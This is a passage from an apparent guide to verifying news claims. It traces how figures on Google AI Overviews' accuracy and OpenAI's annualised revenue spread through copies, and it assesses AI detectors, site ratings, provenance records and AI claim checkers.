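A plausible explanation for the gap is that Xu and colleagues checked each claim against the full text of the cited pages, while Oumi used only the passages that Google's links pointed to. Webb accepts that Google may also have used text elsewhere on those pages. The searches and judges also differed. A reader who clicks a link can scroll down, so the 11.0% is probably nearer to what that reader would find. Both figures measure whether the sources support the claims, not whether the claims are true,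 so neither confirms the 91%.

Neither open copy of the *Times* article carries a correction, though syndicated copies can miss later ones.

### Write down what has been established

A short written note stops the claim from growing again in memory. For this one, it might read:

In February 2026 Oumi, an AI start-up working for *The New York Times*, tested Google's AI Overviews on obscure factual questions with fixed answers. Of the 1,609 Overviews Oumi could assess, 91% gave the right answer, according to an AI judge. Google disputes the test, and no independent test has repeated the result. Sources: Webb's account for Oumi, 14 April 2026; the *Times* article, read in the Miami Herald's copy.

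In conversation, "91% right on one test of trivia questions last February" would do. It is only a little longer than "91% accurate" and much harder to misunderstand. The hourly figure should appear in the note only with its assumptions.

Naming the copy is useful because it may differ from the original, and recording the date is useful because pages change. A reader who expects a dispute should also save the page.

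### Where the method comes from

Professional fact-checkers have long worked in roughly this way. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew described part of it in *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), after watching ten historians, ten fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it, and official-looking logos and web addresses often misled them. The fact-checkers used what Wineburg and McGrew called lateral reading. They glanced at the site, then opened new tabs to find out what others knew about whoever ran it, and they reached better conclusions in much less time.

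Mike Caulfield, a specialist in teaching people to judge online information, turned such habits into four moves called SIFT: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotations and media to their original context. The steps above are mostly a slower version of the fourth, but they add comparing denominators and dates, because a retelling can link to the right source and still get the number wrong.

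Caulfield's third move needs some care with automated news because the other coverage may all come from the same source, as the articles about the 91% do.

Teaching these skills seems to work, at least for a while. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues report on six 50-minute lessons taught in high-school government classes in one American school district. The 271 students who were taught the lessons improved significantly more at judging online material than 228 similar students in ordinary classes. Jessica Brodsky and colleagues found much the same in a college civics course in 2021. The 136 students who studied a curriculum Caulfield helped develop were more likely than 94 others to read laterally and to judge correctly whether information was trustworthy.

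Neither study assigned individual students to the lessons at random, and Brodsky and colleagues couldn't say whether the improvement lasted. Both tested whether students could judge a website or a post, which is a different task from tracing a statistic through five rewrites. A student could learn to distrust Feedbagel and still not know to ask what the 37% was a share of.

Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them, and that the effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources. This is a good reason to search for a number or quotation and follow it to its origin, instead of pasting in a headline and counting the sites that agree.

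### How often readers open the sources

People rarely click through from an AI Overview to the sources it cites. Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center studied a month of browsing by 900 American adults, who clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often after a page with an Overview (26% of the time) than after a page without one (16%).

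This work is a record of what people did in March 2025, though Chandler calls it a "survey from July 2025". The record is better evidence than a survey, because people may not remember or admit how rarely they check.

The 1% figure may be slightly too low, since the researchers counted only the first three links in each Overview. They also collected the results pages in April, after the searches, so Google may have originally shown people something different. The comparison can't prove that Overviews cause people to click less, because Google tends to show them for questions that a short answer can settle. The association remained when the researchers accounted for the length and form of the search. Xu and colleagues also cite a randomised experiment in which Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%, which does point to a causal effect.

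Montti (2026), in *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks*, reports on a study of more than 1,000 users of Google's AI search that found fewer clicks to other sites. Ortiz (2026), in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, writes that she usually believes whatever the Overview tells her, even though she covers AI as a reporter.

Readers do click more in some settings. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that *The Washington Post* ran with 37,561 readers in October and November 2024, before it launched an AI search tool for its archive. Some readers got only the usual search results, while others also got an AI answer that cited up to five articles. With the AI answer, the share of searches followed by a click on a cited article was 14 percentage points higher. Clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 points,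 so readers opened fewer articles per search. But they searched more, and opened 6% more articles each overall.

These people had come to a newspaper's site for its journalism, and the links kept them on that site, so they probably had more reason to click than someone who asks Google a quick question. Their clicks also weren't necessarily attempts to check the answer. Lee and colleagues point out that a reader may open an article for more detail, to verify the answer or to fill a gap in it, and that their data can't separate these motives.

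## What can be checked when the original is paywalled or its sources are unnamed?

A reader who can't open the original report can still usually find out who obtained the facts, roughly how, and which other articles merely repeated them. Confirming the facts is harder, especially when the sources are anonymous. Reports of OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a full year) in autumn 2026 are an example. In late September several outlets put it at almost $70 billion. On 8 October the *Financial Times* reported that it was nearer $50 billion. The *Financial Times*, Bloomberg and The Information did much of the reporting. All three charge for access, and almost all their sources were unnamed.

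### Lawful ways round a paywall

| Route | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Syndicated copy | The wording that the original outlet licensed | Passages missing from the licensed version, later corrections |
| News agency's own version | The main facts, and whether the agency has its own source | Details that only the first outlet has |
| Library subscription, often online with a library card | The full text | Charts and later updates, which some databases omit |
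| Gift link from a subscriber | The full text as it now stands | Earlier wording, if the outlet has changed it |
| Free headline and opening | The main claim, often with its attribution and the reporters' names | Caveats and denials further down |
| The reporter's posts and interviews | How the reporter understands the story, and sometimes how he or she got it | The article's exact wording |
| Documents and people that the report names | Whether the underlying fact is right | Anything that only the unnamed sources know |

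For the OpenAI story, the agency version was the most useful. The Utah broadcaster KSL carries a free copy of the Reuters report of 8 October, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. The report gives the new figure and the main reason it differed from the old one. But the *Financial Times* cited documents that OpenAI had shared with investors, while Reuters cited a person, so the free copy can't show what the documents contain.

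The opening of a paywalled article can be surprisingly informative. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*, an old exclusive in The Information by Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo, has one free sentence, which gives the new figure, the previous one and the number of sources (two people "with knowledge of the figure"). It doesn't explain how the revenue was counted, which turned out to be the detail that mattered in 2026.

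The headline and description of The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) are riskier to rely on. According to the description, OpenAI had previously indicated $70 billion, but a source told CNN that the figure did not come from OpenAI. Anyone who reads only the description won't know that the figure's origin is disputed.

When a report names an expert or a document, the reader can consult that source directly. Axios, for example, got its explanation of the accounting from Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who publishes her own newsletter. She can confirm how the rules work, but not what OpenAI earned.

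### How to read an anonymous attribution

"People familiar with the matter" means the journalist knows who the sources are and believes they have relevant knowledge. The phrase could describe a finance director, or someone who received a forwarded email from the director's adviser. The exact wording still helps a little. "People" means at least two sources. Someone familiar with "the documents" has probably seen them, whereas someone familiar with "the matter" may only have heard about it.

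An unnamed source may also have an interest in the story. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* describes one person's comments to the broadcaster CNBC as "an apparent pushback". Technology shares were falling that day because of the missing $20 billion, and the person had offered an innocent explanation for it. The explanation may well be right, and Reuters and Axios heard much the same, though possibly from the same person.

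Credits and disclaimers are easy to misread:

- **"Reuters could not verify"** means that Reuters is passing on someone else's claim and has not established it independently. It doesn't mean that Reuters doubts the claim. Reporters often add this line minutes after a rival's exclusive, before anybody has returned their calls.
- **"First reported by the *Financial Times*"** gives credit, and can appear both in articles that confirm a story and in articles that only repeat it. The reader has to look for a second source elsewhere in the text, such as "a person familiar with the matter told Reuters".
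- **"Declined to comment"** and **"did not respond"** confirm nothing. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg and did not respond to Reuters.

The KSL page's web address still ends in "ft-reports", but the headline now ends in "source says". KSL posted the article at 3.12 p.m. and updated it at 8.11 p.m., so Reuters probably began by repeating the *Financial Times* and found its own source later that day. A site that rewrote the early version and never checked for updates would still attribute the story to the *Financial Times* alone.

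### When ten articles are one piece of evidence

Suppose an outlet is three times as likely to run a story if it is true as if it is false, and a reader starts with even odds that the story is true. One report triples those odds to 3 to 1, a 75% probability.

If ten sites copy that report, they would have done so whether it was true or false, so each copy multiplies the odds by one and the probability stays at 75%. If three outlets each get the story separately, the odds become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or about 96%.

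| What the reader has | Odds that the story is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One report and ten copies | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One report and a copy by an outlet that made a useful check | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Two independent reports | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three independent reports | 27 to 1 | 96% |

The third row shows when a copy adds evidence. A site might phone the company before republishing a story, and drop the story if the company can show it is wrong. If the site then publishes 90% of the true stories it picks up but only 45% of the false ones, its copy doubles the odds that the story is true. The check only helps if it can stop a story for being false. Software that compares a rewrite with the original will approve every faithful copy, whether the story is true or false, so its approval doesn't change the odds.

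The threefold ratio is an illustration. A careful newspaper probably has a higher ratio, and a content farm that publishes whatever attracts clicks has a ratio close to one, even when it publishes first. The starting odds also matter. If a claim is so surprising that a reader gives it one chance in ten of being true, a single report with a threefold ratio raises that to only 25%, and three independent ones raise it to 75%.

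Readers can also overestimate how independent two reports are. If two newspapers speak to the same investor, the second report makes it more likely that the investor made the claim, but doesn't show that the investor's arithmetic was right.

### Who reported the $70 billion

Axios seems to have published the story first. On 29 September, at 14:15 UTC, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's revenue was nearing $70 billion a year, up more than 70% since the start of July. Mills attributed this to "sources familiar with the financials". Mills noted Axios could not immediately learn about OpenAI's expenses, but did not explain how sales through partners were counted in the revenue figure.

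Less than an hour later, an AI-generated version appeared on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *OpenAI年度经常性收入据称已接近700亿美元* (2026). It credits Axios and its unnamed sources, keeps the caveat about expenses, and discloses the use of AI at the end. Its one small error is to treat Axios's two descriptions of the same growth in business sales as if one were part of the other.

About two hours later, the Pakistani newspaper The News International published *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026). The article introduces the figure with "In a recent update" and gives no source, so a reader could easily think OpenAI had announced it. In this case, the machine-written article was much easier to trace than the other.

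CNBC reported $68 billion, and the slightly different number suggests that it had its own information. Reuters says it also reported almost $70 billion. The Next Web, a technology site, repeated the figure on 1 October and credited Axios. So perhaps two or three outlets did their own reporting, and many more copied them. Even the original reports probably went back to one figure circulating among investors.

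Anyone who knew OpenAI's quarterly revenue could have suspected, without knowing any of the sources, that the $70 billion figure used a different method of counting. Reuters gives second-quarter revenue as $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year. If revenue had grown 70% to reach $70 billion, it must have started the third quarter at about $41 billion a year. Sales can rise within a quarter, but probably not by that much. Starting from $29 billion, the same 70% growth gives about $50 billion.

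### What Axios found in October

The $70 billion figure for OpenAI's annualized revenue used a different accounting method from the company's own, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Axios's sources said investors wanted a figure they could compare directly with Anthropic's, so the $70 billion "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue. Mills also acknowledged that Axios was among the outlets that had reported the $70 billion figure.

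This is probably broadly right, but it may not account for the whole gap. Reuters calculated that Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 16% of each sale. If OpenAI's partners kept the same share, their cut would make up at most $11 billion of a $70 billion total, even if every sale went through a partner. The larger figure must also have included sales from which OpenAI records little or no revenue, or contained some other mistake.

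The outlets also disagree about who produced it. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, set out the competing accounts for The Next Web:

| Outlet | Where the $70 billion came from |
|---|---|
| *Financial Times* | OpenAI's own investors, who were trying to make a direct comparison with Anthropic |
| CNN | Not from OpenAI, according to a source familiar with the documents |
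| Reuters | OpenAI indicated it to investors at a separate event |
| The Information | One unnamed investor's estimate |

According to The Information, the investor made the estimate after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualised revenue had grown 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Bloomberg and The Information had reported that the figure passed $40 billion by mid-August. Another possible mistake is that someone applied the 70% growth to that number instead of the lower one from June, which would give $68 billion, the figure CNBC reported. The match may be a coincidence, and no outlet in Dina's chronology offers this explanation.

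Dina's article is derivative, but it is more useful on this question than most of the reports it draws on, because it links to each outlet, describes each source, and mentions that The Next Web had repeated the Axios figure.

### How the correction spread

News of the new figure spread as fast as news of the old one, and changed more as it was repeated. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* (2026) appeared the same day and attributed the gap to investors who had "miscalculated", which goes further than describing an attempt at comparison. Hürriyet Daily News gave the chipmaker Nvidia as an example of the partners involved, whereas Reuters and Axios described the partners as cloud providers.

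Wheatley (2026) wrote in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, for the technology site SiliconANGLE, that outlets had reported the $68 billion two months earlier, but Axios had published its scoop nine days earlier. He also quoted "an anonymous source" without naming the outlet that had spoken to them. The source's explanation matches the one that Hürriyet attributes to CNBC's source, and the article links to CNBC, so this was probably the same person. A reader counting sources would count that person twice.

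SnipVote, a site where readers choose between AI summaries, published two summaries of the same CNBC story. One puts revenue $20 billion below an earlier figure of $70 billion, and the other puts it $18 billion below an earlier figure of $68 billion. A reader of SnipVote's *OpenAI annualised revenues $20B less than previously signalled* (2026) could not tell which is nearer to the original without opening CNBC's page. The $18 billion summary also includes advice to software developers to prepare for price rises, which is not news.

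*OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026), on Auton AI News, calls the gap "a methodology story, not a collapse story", which is a fair reading. But it dates the investor documents to 8 October, and none of the other accounts gives that date. The *Financial Times* published its report that day, so Blake may have confused the two dates.

On 2 December, Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, still reported the change as a collapse, writing that OpenAI had admitted to a "nearly $20 billion plummet" from what it told investors a month earlier. The earlier and later figures were both for September. Revenue had been growing quickly, and only the estimate had fallen. Landymore linked to a Reuters report for OpenAI's use of annualised figures, and readers could have found the explanation in the free KSL copy of that report.

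On 9 October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualised revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, the same number as the discredited figure for September. A search for "OpenAI $70 billion" now returns both, and a careless summary could use one to support the other. By 4 December *The Wall Street Journal* was reporting that OpenAI had fallen behind its internal targets. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) handles this well by naming the *Journal* and noting that the sources were "people familiar with the matter", so a reader can tell that the share prices are easy to check and the targets aren't.

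### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, a source makes a claim, others repeat it, and the source then cites them as independent confirmation. In 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, added an invented nickname for the coati, "Brazilian aardvark", to Wikipedia's entry on the animal. Newspapers repeated it, and the entry later cited one of them as evidence for the nickname. The publications were real, but the nickname's only source was Breves's joke. Eric Randall recounted the case in *The New Yorker* in 2014.

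In March 2023, James Vincent described in *The Verge* a nearly circular chain of citations involving AI systems. Somebody on the forum Hacker News joked that Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard, and somebody else used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the event. When a user asked Bard when it would shut down, Bard replied that it already had, and cited the forum comment. The user posted the answer on Twitter, and a news site wrote about the post. Microsoft's Bing chatbot then told people that Bard had shut down, citing the news site's article, which was genuine but was about Bard's mistake. The chain wasn't fully circular because the claim never got back to the forum.

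Something similar could have happened with OpenAI's revenue. If The Information is right that the $70 billion began as one investor's estimate, that investor could have read the figure in Axios and felt sure it was correct. There is no evidence that this happened. The danger is greatest when few people can check a figure, because each of them may assume the others know more.

Circular citation is hard to notice because each page has a source. A reader can check for it by listing who got the claim from whom, with dates, and looking for a source that did not get it from anyone else. If there isn't one, the reader has found no evidence for the claim, however many pages repeat it.

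### How to word a claim that stops there

When a claim can't be traced any further, a report of it should give the outlet that obtained it, the kind of source and the date. On 29 September a reader could have written, "Axios reported today, citing unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's finances, that its annualised revenue is nearing $70 billion." Unlike "OpenAI makes $70 billion a year", that sentence remained true after the correction.

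If the reader has seen only a retelling, the wording should make that clear, as in "The Information reported, according to The Next Web, that the figure came from one investor".

"Reportedly" is a poor substitute for naming whoever did the reporting. "Multiple outlets report" is worse unless the writer knows that at least two of them had their own sources. "Confirmed" should be kept for claims that someone with separate knowledge has supported, and it helps to say who.

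In early December, a sound summary of the revenue figure would be: "OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to documents cited by the *Financial Times* and an unnamed person who spoke to Reuters. An earlier figure of almost $70 billion seems to reflect a different way of counting partners' sales, and accounts conflict over who produced it."

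A public prospectus from OpenAI could settle the question, since it would probably include the company's quarterly revenue and how it treats partner sales. OpenAI confidentially submitted paperwork for a stock market listing in June but has since postponed the listing. The prospectus might never show how an investor arrived at $70 billion.

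## Can software tell a reader which articles to trust?

No program can yet reliably tell whether a news article is true. Some software can answer narrower questions, which may save a reader part of the work of tracing.

| Tool | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AI detector | Did an AI system probably write these words? | Whether they are true |
| Source rating | Does this site usually behave responsibly? | Whether this article is right |
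| Provenance record | Who published this file, and has anyone changed it since? | Whether the publisher was right |
| AI claim checker | Does this source support this sentence? | Whether the source is right |

### How well AI detectors work

Most counts of AI-written news rely on Pangram. In *How does Pangram work?* (Aerts, 2026), the company compares detection to identifying an author. Training gives a chatbot steady preferences in wording, and a detector that has seen enough human and AI text can learn to recognise them. GPTZero, a rival, relies on how surprising each word is and how much that varies across the text, according to Epoch AI, a research group that has tested both. Both tools produce a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which the software flags a text as AI-written. A lower cut-off catches more AI text but also flags more human writing.

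Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020, including 300 news articles, and on AI versions of the same passages. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on blogs, fiction and scientific writing.

| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human news articles wrongly flagged (2025) | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
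| Human blogs, fiction and science wrongly flagged (2026) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI text from a simple prompt missed (2026) | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| AI text imitating a particular author missed (2026) | 10% | 11% | 18% |

These are good results, but Jabarian and Imas set each detector's cut-off to suit their own test passages, which makes all of them look better than they otherwise would. Their fourth detector, an old free model, flagged 78% of the human-written news articles as AI-generated, so a tool called an "AI detector" may not be reliable.

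The best detectors did much worse on real websites. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) first confirmed that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent AI models. They then collected 105 articles from seven sites that journalists had exposed as publishers of AI slop. Each detector judged about 30% of the articles to be human-written. The operators may have edited or disguised the text, or the sites may have copied some of the articles from other people. Allaham and Diakopoulos could not tell, and assumed that AI had written all 105. Copying matters because any detector will judge a reporter's paragraphs to be human-written even if a site has stolen them word for word.

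### Edited, translated and very short text

Many news articles are partly human and partly machine-written, because a reporter may write a story and have a chatbot tidy it. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini to improve the prose of 642 abstracts from academic papers. The AI detector Pangram flagged 64% of the reworked abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the untouched abstracts from 2013–15.

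The researchers then put the AI rewrites through a "humaniser", software that rewords AI text to evade detection, and each detector flagged 4% or fewer. An honest reporter who polishes her own work with AI may therefore be more likely to be flagged than a content farm that disguises its output. The test probably overstates her risk, because Karr and colleagues asked for a fairly free rewrite, not a few corrections. They also used an older version of Pangram, and the company's chief executive has since said that its current detector distinguishes polished text from fully generated text.

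Translation also makes a detector's result harder to interpret. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the company's documentation, gives a false-alarm rate of 0.17% for human academic writing translated with Google Translate, against 0.02% for academic writing in English. The translated sample had only 600 texts, so 0.17% represents one false alarm. AI translation is a harder case, and *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) reports that Pangram's documentation for its October version lists it as out of scope. A flag on Il Sole 24 Ore's AI-translated article would correctly identify the English wording as AI-generated but would have no bearing on the Italian reporting.

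Detectors miss AI text more often when it isn't in English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English AI texts in a test collection, most of them news, essays and scientific writing from 2023-era models. It wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from before 2022.

Detectors can also be less accurate on short texts. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested detectors on Kazakh, and one wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages at full length and 24.4% when they were cut to their first 50 words. Many app digests are no longer than that. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram remained accurate on English passages under 50 words, but its rivals did not.

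deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, shows how this can affect one writer. A reader accused him of using AI in an old essay, and Pangram rated the passage in question, about 300 words, as 100% AI-written. He then submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, and Pangram rated it 100% human. He says that he used no AI at all. Substack, the platform that publishes his newsletter, has built Pangram into its site so that any user can scan a post, as 404 Media reported.

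A "mixed" result deserves even less weight than an "AI" result. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms on essays written before ChatGPT when only "AI" results are counted, but far more when "mixed" results are counted too.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector can be wrong about half of the articles it flags if AI-written articles are rare enough. Suppose that 9% of articles are AI-written, roughly the share that Russell and colleagues found in American newspapers, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of human-written articles. Out of 10,000 articles, 900 are AI-written, and the detector flags 855 of those. It also flags 91 of the 9,100 that people wrote, so about 90% of its 946 flags are right.

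At a newspaper where only 100 of 10,000 articles are AI-written, the same detector flags 95 of those 100 and 99 of the 9,900 written by humans. Slightly more than half of the articles it flags were therefore written by humans.

| AI-written share | AI articles caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags per 10,000 articles | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 95% | 1% | 855 | 91 | 90% |
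| 9% | 70% | 1% | 630 | 91 | 87% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |

All these inputs are illustrative. The false-alarm rate matters most, and for the best detectors it is probably well under 1% on ordinary English news. But nobody knows the rate for particular kinds of article, such as translations or articles polished by a chatbot.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes. Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors of different designs on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both flagged 5,278 of the pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance. If two detectors with the 1% false-alarm rate above were this independent, they would both flag only about one of the 9,900 human articles and about 90 of the 100 AI-written ones, so nearly every double flag would be right. Two detectors from the same company help less. Pangram 4 missed 36%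 of the AI texts that Pangram's free model had missed, but only 4% of those the free model had caught.

Alexios Mantzarlis, co-founder of the digital-deception site Indicator, designed 588 AI texts to evade the AI detector Pangram, and 86% of them did. He still told the Reuters Institute that it was probably "a pretty solid tool" for large collections, such as a newsroom's recent output. He worried about its use on individual articles, which is how most readers would use it.

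A flag on a newspaper article is some evidence of inaccuracy, since Russell and colleagues found wrong or invented claims far more often in the articles that Pangram had flagged. But they found none in most of the flagged articles. A flag is therefore a good reason to trace the article's main claim before repeating it, but not enough to call the article false.

### A detector inside the newsroom

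On 10 September 2026 Press Gazette launched Made by Humans, a tool that checks stories before publication. *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication* (Ponsford, 2026) describes how the tool runs inside the software a newsroom uses to prepare its stories and warns editors who are about to publish a story with signs of AI. Ponsford edits Press Gazette and devised the tool, which the Irish company Flip-Pay built.

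Press Gazette's newsroom tool labels an item "AI Generated", "AI Assisted" or "Human Made", and the editor decides whether to go ahead. It handles English, French, Spanish and German, keeps a record of every check, and comes with a badge that publishers can show on their sites. Pangram checks the text, and identifAI checks pictures, video and audio. *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool enabling editors to check for AI-generated content* (AOP, 2026), an announcement on the site of a British publishers' association, gives the two suppliers' own accuracy figures, including one false alarm in 10,000 for Pangram and 91.8% accuracy for identifAI on audio.

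An editor is much better placed than a reader to use a detector, because the editor can ask the writer for notes and earlier drafts. There also seems to be demand for detectors among publishers. In Press Gazette's August survey of more than 200 people in the industry, 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use. Press Gazette now sells a remedy for AI fakes, so its coverage of them deserves a little more caution than before.

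The tool grew out of Press Gazette's discovery of more than 1,000 articles that quoted fake or AI-generated experts. The tool might catch some of these, but an expert's comment is often only a sentence or two, and short text is difficult for a detector. The image check might have caught the altered photograph of Thai policemen that fooled several British papers. Neither check is designed to catch a misquotation like the one of Pierre Poilievre in *The New York Times*, and an article that a person wrote from a false source would pass as "Human Made".

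### Ratings judge sites

NewsGuard's analysts rate whole sites, and the company holds data on more than 35,000 news and information sources. A site can score up to 100 points on nine criteria. Not repeatedly publishing false content counts most, at 22 points. Other criteria include gathering information responsibly, correcting errors, separating news from opinion, and being open about owners and authors. The analysts write up their reasons and contact a site before criticising it. NewsGuard's list of AI content farms uses separate criteria.

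Some politicians and rated sites object strongly to NewsGuard. Brendan Carr, then a member of America's Federal Communications Commission and now its chairman, accused it in November 2024 of belonging to a "censorship cartel". The left-leaning site Consortium News sued in 2023, complaining that NewsGuard had put a warning on the site's whole archive of more than 20,000 articles because of objections to six. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2025.

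The political complaint is hard to settle because judging what is false often means taking a side. Hause Lin and colleagues compared several organisations' ratings of news sites in 2023 and found that they mostly agreed, which is some reassurance. The raters could share a bias, but NewsGuard's scores are unlikely to be explained by a quirk of its own. Consortium News's complaint about scale is fair, and it applies to any site rating. A low score also warns readers off a site's good articles, and a high score encourages them to trust its bad ones. The *Telegraph* is far more careful than a content farm, but it still printed the policemen story.

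A rating is also based on a site's past, and a trusted name can change hands. The *Ashland Daily Tidings*, an Oregon newspaper, closed in 2023. Oregon Public Broadcasting reported in 2024 that somebody had taken over its website and was publishing other outlets' stories, apparently reworked with AI, under the names of real journalists. Brown Brothers Media did something similar on a larger scale with the titles it bought. Until an analyst reviews the site again, the old score stays in place and misleads readers who check it. The date of a rating and any recent change of owner are therefore as important as the score.

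Ratings are most useful once a reader has traced a claim to an unfamiliar site. NewsGuard reports that the AI content farm CitizenWatchReport spread the false claim that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media then repeated the claim, and it reached large social media accounts in the United States. A reader who saw it there would have had to trace it to CitizenWatchReport before the site's rating could help.

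### Provenance records stop at a rewrite

Content Credentials are records attached to a file that can show who made it, when, with what device, and how it was edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and OpenAI, maintains the standard behind them.

The publisher's software calculates a short code from the exact contents of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature using a matching public key. If someone changes the file afterwards, the code no longer matches. A valid signature and a matching code are strong evidence of who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but they don't show that the contents are true. Adobe's Andy Parsons, who sits on C2PA's steering committee, told the Reuters Institute that credentials are "not a way to detect the truth". A person could photograph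 an AI-generated picture with a suitable camera and get a valid record of a real photograph.

Credentials are still uncommon on online images and even less common on text. Recent versions of the standard let a publisher attach a record to plain text using invisible characters, but few news sites seem to do so. Many programs also strip out these characters when somebody copies and pastes a passage.

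Suppose the invented *Northmoor Echo* signed its article about the cracked dam. A reader could then check whether a copy on another site was the *Echo*'s real text or a forgery. If an AI system rewrote the article, the new text would have no record attached. The site publishing the rewrite could sign it, and the signature would be valid. C2PA's format has a place to list the earlier files used to make a new one, but a site that hides its sources will leave it empty.

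Google's SynthID instead builds a faint statistical pattern into the words that Google's models choose. The pattern could show that Gemini wrote a summary, but not whose reporting the summary was based on. Text from most other companies' models doesn't carry the pattern, and a thorough rewrite would probably remove it.

### Software that checks claims against sources

An AI claim checker assesses whether a source supports a given sentence. Of the four tools, it is the closest to what a reader needs. Redazione Zero's verifiers run this check before publication, Oumi used an AI claim checker in its test of Google, and a reader can do much the same by giving a chatbot an article and its source.

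The best-known accuracy figures are old. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Liyan Tang and colleagues tested checkers on claims that people had labelled. The best, including GPT-4, scored about 75%, where guessing would score 50%. Forrest Sheng Bao and colleagues then collected summaries on which existing checkers disagreed, and even GPT-4o did little better than chance on them. Current models are surely much better, and Xia and colleagues trusted one to check their browser summaries, but there seems to be no recent independent figure for the checkers that newsrooms and readers use.

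Base rates matter here too. Suppose one summary sentence in 40 contradicts its article, as in Xia and colleagues' test, and a checker catches 90% of these sentences but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 2,000 sentences, it would flag 45 of the 50 bad ones and about 98 good ones, so fewer than a third of its flags would be right. This is much less of a problem than it is for an AI detector, because a reader can check a flagged sentence against the source in a minute, while there may be no way to prove who wrote a paragraph.

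The main weakness is that the checker may not be independent of the writer. If the same model writes and checks, it may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way twice. A checker that searches the web for support may find ten rewrites of the article it is checking and count them as ten confirmations.

That risk is growing. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24% of the web pages they could sample in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, factually.co was among the sites whose AI-written pages chatbots cited most often. The site describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool" and admits on its homepage that "Accuracy is hard". A chatbot can therefore support its answer by citing another AI system's attempt to research the same question.

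### Do assistants cite AI content farms?

AI assistants do cite AI-written pages, although how often is uncertain. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They could read 19,154 of the pages that the assistants cited, and Pangram rated about 16% of these as AI-written. The share was 28% for Copilot, 15% for Gemini, 9% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. Pangram may have missed 30% of the AI-written pages on the sites that journalists had exposed. If it missed the same proportion here, the true overall share would be about 23%.

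Most of those pages may not have come from content farms, since they included Reddit posts and pages from American government sites and the *Times of India*. An AI-written page may also be accurate, and the questions weren't about breaking news. The direct evidence on fake news sites is narrower but more worrying. NPR investigated partisan sites posing as local news, and ChatGPT readily cited them.

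Readers can use an assistant more safely by having it find the source and then reading the passage themselves. For OpenAI's revenue, a reader might ask, "Who first reported a figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue in September 2026? Give me the link and the exact sentence." The reader then opens the page and searches for that sentence. If it isn't there, the reader should discard the quotation. If the page credits another outlet, the reader asks about that outlet next.

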